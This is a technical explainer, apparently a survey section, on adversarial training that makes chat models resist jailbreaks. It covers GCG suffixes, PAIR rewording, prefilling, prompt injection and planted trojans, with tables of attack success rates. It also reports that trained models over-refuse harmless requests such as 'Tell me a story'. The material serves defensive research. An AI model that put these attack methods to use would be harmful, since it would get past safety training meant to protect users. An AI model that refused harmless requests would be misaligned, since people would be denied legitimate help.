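Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, perturbed the embeddings instead of the words. They joined the embeddings of a text into one long vector, defined the set as an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around it, and took a single step of length $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raised the loss fastest. They also rescaled the embeddings to a standard size so that the network couldn't make a fixed radius negligible by learning very large embeddings.

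Virtual adversarial training, a related version, needs no labels. It searches for the perturbation that most changes the network's prediction, and trains the network to keep its original prediction under that perturbation. This reduced the error rate on unaltered IMDB reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%.

Miyato and colleagues proposed perturbing embeddings only as a regulariser. They said the method was no longer a defence, because a perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably can't reach the embeddings. Later researchers nevertheless used the same kind of ball in adversarial training to defend chat models.

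Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, give every token its own ball. If $e_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th token, the set is

$$S(x)=\{(e_1+\delta_1,\dots,e_n+\delta_n) : \lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\varepsilon \text{ for every } i\}$$

The whole perturbation can therefore have an $\ell_2$ length of up to $\varepsilon\sqrt n$, so the adversary can make a larger total perturbation to a longer prompt. The radius $\varepsilon$ is a fraction of the average length of the model's token embeddings.

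The adversary can also append real tokens instead of perturbing the embeddings. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about $10^{90}$ possible 20-token endings. R2D2, an adversarial training method that Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, searches these endings with an attack called GCG, which uses gradients to choose promising tokens and then tests them. R2D2 uses 2,570 passes through the model for each example, compared with 20 for ten PGD steps on the embeddings.

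### The objective for a chat model

A chat model has no single correct label. Its training data for this purpose, $\mathcal D_h$, consist of harmful requests $x$, each with a safe reply $y$, usually a refusal, and a harmful reply $\hat y$. The adversary looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful reply most likely:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\delta\in S}\ \log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)$$

Training then minimises

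$$\mathbb E_{\mathcal D_h}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta^*)+\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^*)\big]+\mathbb E_{\mathcal D_u}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term rewards refusal and the second penalises the harmful reply. The third is an ordinary training loss on a separate set of everyday conversations, $\mathcal D_u$, and keeps the model useful. Without it, a model could reach a low loss by refusing everything.

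The objective takes the worst case only over perturbations of harmful requests. Everyday conversations are unperturbed, so the objective doesn't require the model to stay helpful when an ordinary question is oddly worded or resembles a harmful one.

The adversary and the defender optimise different quantities, as in the non-zero-sum game of Robey and colleagues. Suppose one perturbation gives the refusal a probability of 0.5 and the harmful reply 0.3, while another gives the refusal 0.01 and the harmful reply 0.2. The adversary picks the first, which makes the harmful reply more likely, even though the defender's loss on the request is −0.51 there and would be 3.0 at the second.

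The second term also has no lower limit, since the logarithm of a probability can fall without bound. Xhonneux and colleagues found that this term tended to dominate training and produced models that refused harmless requests. Their method, CAT, therefore almost stops rewarding progress beyond a cut-off. A variant, CAPO, drops the everyday conversations and trains the model towards a fixed gap between the two replies, measured relative to the original model. Widening the gap past that target raises the loss again.

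### Results with embedding balls

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models with CAT and tested them on 40 harmful requests. Besides GCG, the table includes PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench is a conversation test scored out of 10. Each cell gives the figures before and after training.

| Model | Radius | GCG success | PAIR success | MMLU | MT-Bench |
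|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.05 | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% | 54.3% → 50.7% | 6.7 → 5.8 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.05 | 42.5% → 5% | 0% → 0% | 43.2% → 43.0% | 6.3 → 6.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.075 | 75% → 5% | 87.5% → 10% | 60.3% → 56.7% | 7.3 → 5.5 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.3 | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% | 69.4% → 67.3% | 8.1 → 7.4 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.3 | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 38.9% → 38.3% | 5.8 → 4.6 |

The radii for Phi-3 and Gemma come from the paper's appendix, and the main text gives 0.1 for both. With only 40 requests, a measured success rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 24%.

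The training still clearly protects every model against GCG, even though it included no real adversarial suffixes. The perturbations seem to be responsible, because GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 points when Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-3 with CAPO's loss but no perturbations. Protection against PAIR is much less reliable.

MMLU understates the loss of usefulness because the standard test omits the chat template, the formatting that marks a text as a conversation. With the template, the CAT-trained Zephyr refused 217 of 5,700 exam questions and the R2D2 model refused 308. The R2D2 model also refused harmless requests such as "Tell me a story" but complied with some harmful ones when they were phrased more politely. It had apparently learned to recognise the style of the training requests.

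R2D2's full training run took about 166 million passes, compared with 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. One PGD step may be enough, since one-step CAPO reduced GCG's success rate against Gemma by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for the ten-step version. Xhonneux and colleagues ran only GCG in this test, so other attacks might find weaknesses it missed.

### Balls around hidden activations

A network turns the embeddings into new lists of numbers, its activations, at each layer. Latent adversarial training perturbs these. If $f$ is the part of the network up to some layer and $g$ is the rest, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, minimise

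$$\sum_i\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Researchers who perturb activations in the deeper layers hope that these layers represent concepts, so that a small change there can trigger a failure even if no one knows which text would trigger it. They use the set to train the model and don't assume that an attacker can alter activations. Some of the states in the set can't arise from any input.

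The radius is hard to interpret because two activations may vary over very different ranges, so the same change can be small for one and large for the other. Casper and colleagues tried a distance that corrects for this and found no clear difference. They also clipped the perturbed activations to the range seen in the current batch.

In this version the sum runs over examples of good behaviour, and the adversary tries to raise the loss on them. The results on Llama2-7B were mixed. On one of two datasets, the method removed unwanted text more effectively than embedding perturbations did. It removed trojans, which are hidden triggers planted in the training data, more effectively on one dataset and less effectively on the other. Some settings of either method made the trojans harder to remove.

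*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a targeted adversary, as in the chat objective above. The adversary perturbs the activations at four layers, each within its own $\ell_2$ ball, to make a specific harmful reply more likely. It may perturb them only at the prompt positions, because the adversary and the model are optimized towards different replies.

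The table gives attack success rates for Llama3-8B. A prefilling attack writes the first words of the model's reply.

| Training | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training, no perturbations | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 63.9% |
| With embedding and activation perturbations | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 61.3% |

Refusal training alone achieved most of the improvement against prefilling and GCG, so the perturbations account for less of it here than in the experiments with CAPO. They matter most against PAIR. The table also doesn't show how much of their effect comes from the activation balls and how much from the embedding balls.

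On Llama2-7B, the combined method did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model and about 36 times fewer GPU hours. Sheshadri and colleagues could still bypass the trained Llama3 model's defenses with manual attacks.

### Combining paraphrases with embedding balls

*MixAT* (2025) centres the ball on a paraphrase. If $R(x)$ is a set of persuasive rewordings of a harmful request, the perturbation set is

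$$S(x)=\{x'+\delta : x'\in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\}$$

This perturbation set is a collection of balls, one around each rewording of the request. Training picks a rewording at random and runs PGD from there, so it searches for the worst case only among perturbations of that rewording. Half of the batches use the original request instead. DualAT, a simpler variant, trains on unperturbed rewordings and on a ball around the original request.

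The next table is for Zephyr-7B, again with 40 harmful requests. "Any attack" counts a request as a failure if at least one of the paper's attacks succeeds. The last column is the share of 250 harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model answers.

| Training | Paraphrases | PAIR | GCG | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
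| R2D2 | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 40.0% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| DualAT | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG examples | 0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Training on embedding balls protects mainly against suffix attacks, while training on paraphrases protects mainly against rewording. Most of the gain comes from using both, since DualAT already reduces the "any attack" rate to 22.5%. Perturbing the rewordings helps further, particularly against PAIR.

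Evaluations can also vary widely, as in the CAT row. Xhonneux and colleagues reported a PAIR success rate of 10% for Zephyr, but the rate for the model they released was 42.5% here.

Training with MixAT reduced usefulness more on the other models. The "any attack" rate was 25% on Llama3-8B, 15% on Qwen2.5-14B and 7.5% on Qwen2.5-32B, but these models answered only 40% to 47% of the harmless requests, compared with at least 98% before training. A published Llama3 model trained with activation perturbations had a higher "any attack" rate of 40%, but it answered 63.6% of the harmless requests.

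Training Zephyr with MixAT cost about \$11, compared with \$20 for CAT and \$192 for R2D2. Adding GCG examples raised the cost of MixAT to about \$80. Generating all the adversarial examples in advance from the original model roughly doubled the "any attack" rate, from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama3. (The paper gives both 12.5% and 15% for the standard Zephyr model.) As in the example with two data points, saved adversarial examples go out of date once $\theta$ changes.

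### Does a continuous ball cover real prompts?

The embedding balls in these experiments are far too small to contain every prompt an attacker might write, so a low worst-case loss in the ball doesn't guarantee safety against all of them. Two embeddings of average length at right angles to each other are 1.41 average lengths apart, and the radii above are at most 0.3. A typical ball may therefore contain no real token except the original. Prompts with an appended suffix are also outside the set, because perturbations within the ball don't change the number of tokens.

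Any protection against real prompts therefore depends on the model generalising from points in embedding space that no text maps to. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theory of why this can work. In its simplified setting, the upper bound on the error under real adversarial prompts falls as the embedding radius grows. The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which describe how widely the embeddings spread in different directions.

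Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but the reported p-value of 0.0075 matches a sample of only about four models, all versions of Gemma. The fall in GCG's success across five models is better evidence, though it covers only one style of attack. The results with PAIR show that protection against suffixes does not always extend to rewording.

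*SecPO* (2026) tested embedding perturbations in training against prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a document that the model is processing. The baseline, Llama-3.1-8B trained on a fixed set of textual attacks, had an attack success rate of 1.8%. Adding embedding perturbations in six different ways raised the rate to between 2.2% and 7.0%. The rest of the paper uses textual attacks, partly because real attackers supply text. Six settings on one model can't rule out a better one, but they show that embedding perturbations don't automatically improve on good textual examples.

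*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same embedding ball around each request but changes the expectation over requests. The adversary can give harder requests more weight, up to a limit on how far the weights may depart from the original data. If four requests have worst-case losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the ordinary average is 2, but an adversary who can put half the weight on the last request raises it to 3. This concentrates training on the requests where the model is weakest.

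### Confidence that hides weaknesses

Attacks on text classifiers often change a word, check whether the model's confidence falls, and keep the change if it does. If the confidence barely moves, the attack can't tell which changes help. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, which exposed the false gains from DDi, shows that this can happen without adversarial training.

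The experiment divided an ordinary film-review classifier's logits by a very small number, which made the classifier overconfident without changing its decisions. Its accuracy under a synonym attack rose from 20.4% to 59.3%, then fell back to 20.5% once the attacker corrected for the overconfidence.

PGD-AT on the embeddings can produce misleadingly high scores in the same way. With scaled gradients, a PGD-trained model appeared to reach 64.5%, but the same correction reduced this to 25.2%. That is only about five points better than the ordinary model, so the embedding ball gave a small but real amount of protection against synonyms. Restricting the perturbations to blends of synonyms' embeddings, which should be closer to real text, did slightly worse at 23.5%.

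These tests cover classifiers, and chat models may behave differently. Xhonneux and colleagues partially checked their chat models by removing the limit on the embedding perturbation. The attack then reduced the loss on the harmful reply to zero for every model, so the gradients could still guide it. This makes masked gradients an unlikely explanation for robustness to embedding attacks. The check is weaker evidence about robustness to GCG, which has to find real tokens and could still fail because its search is poor.
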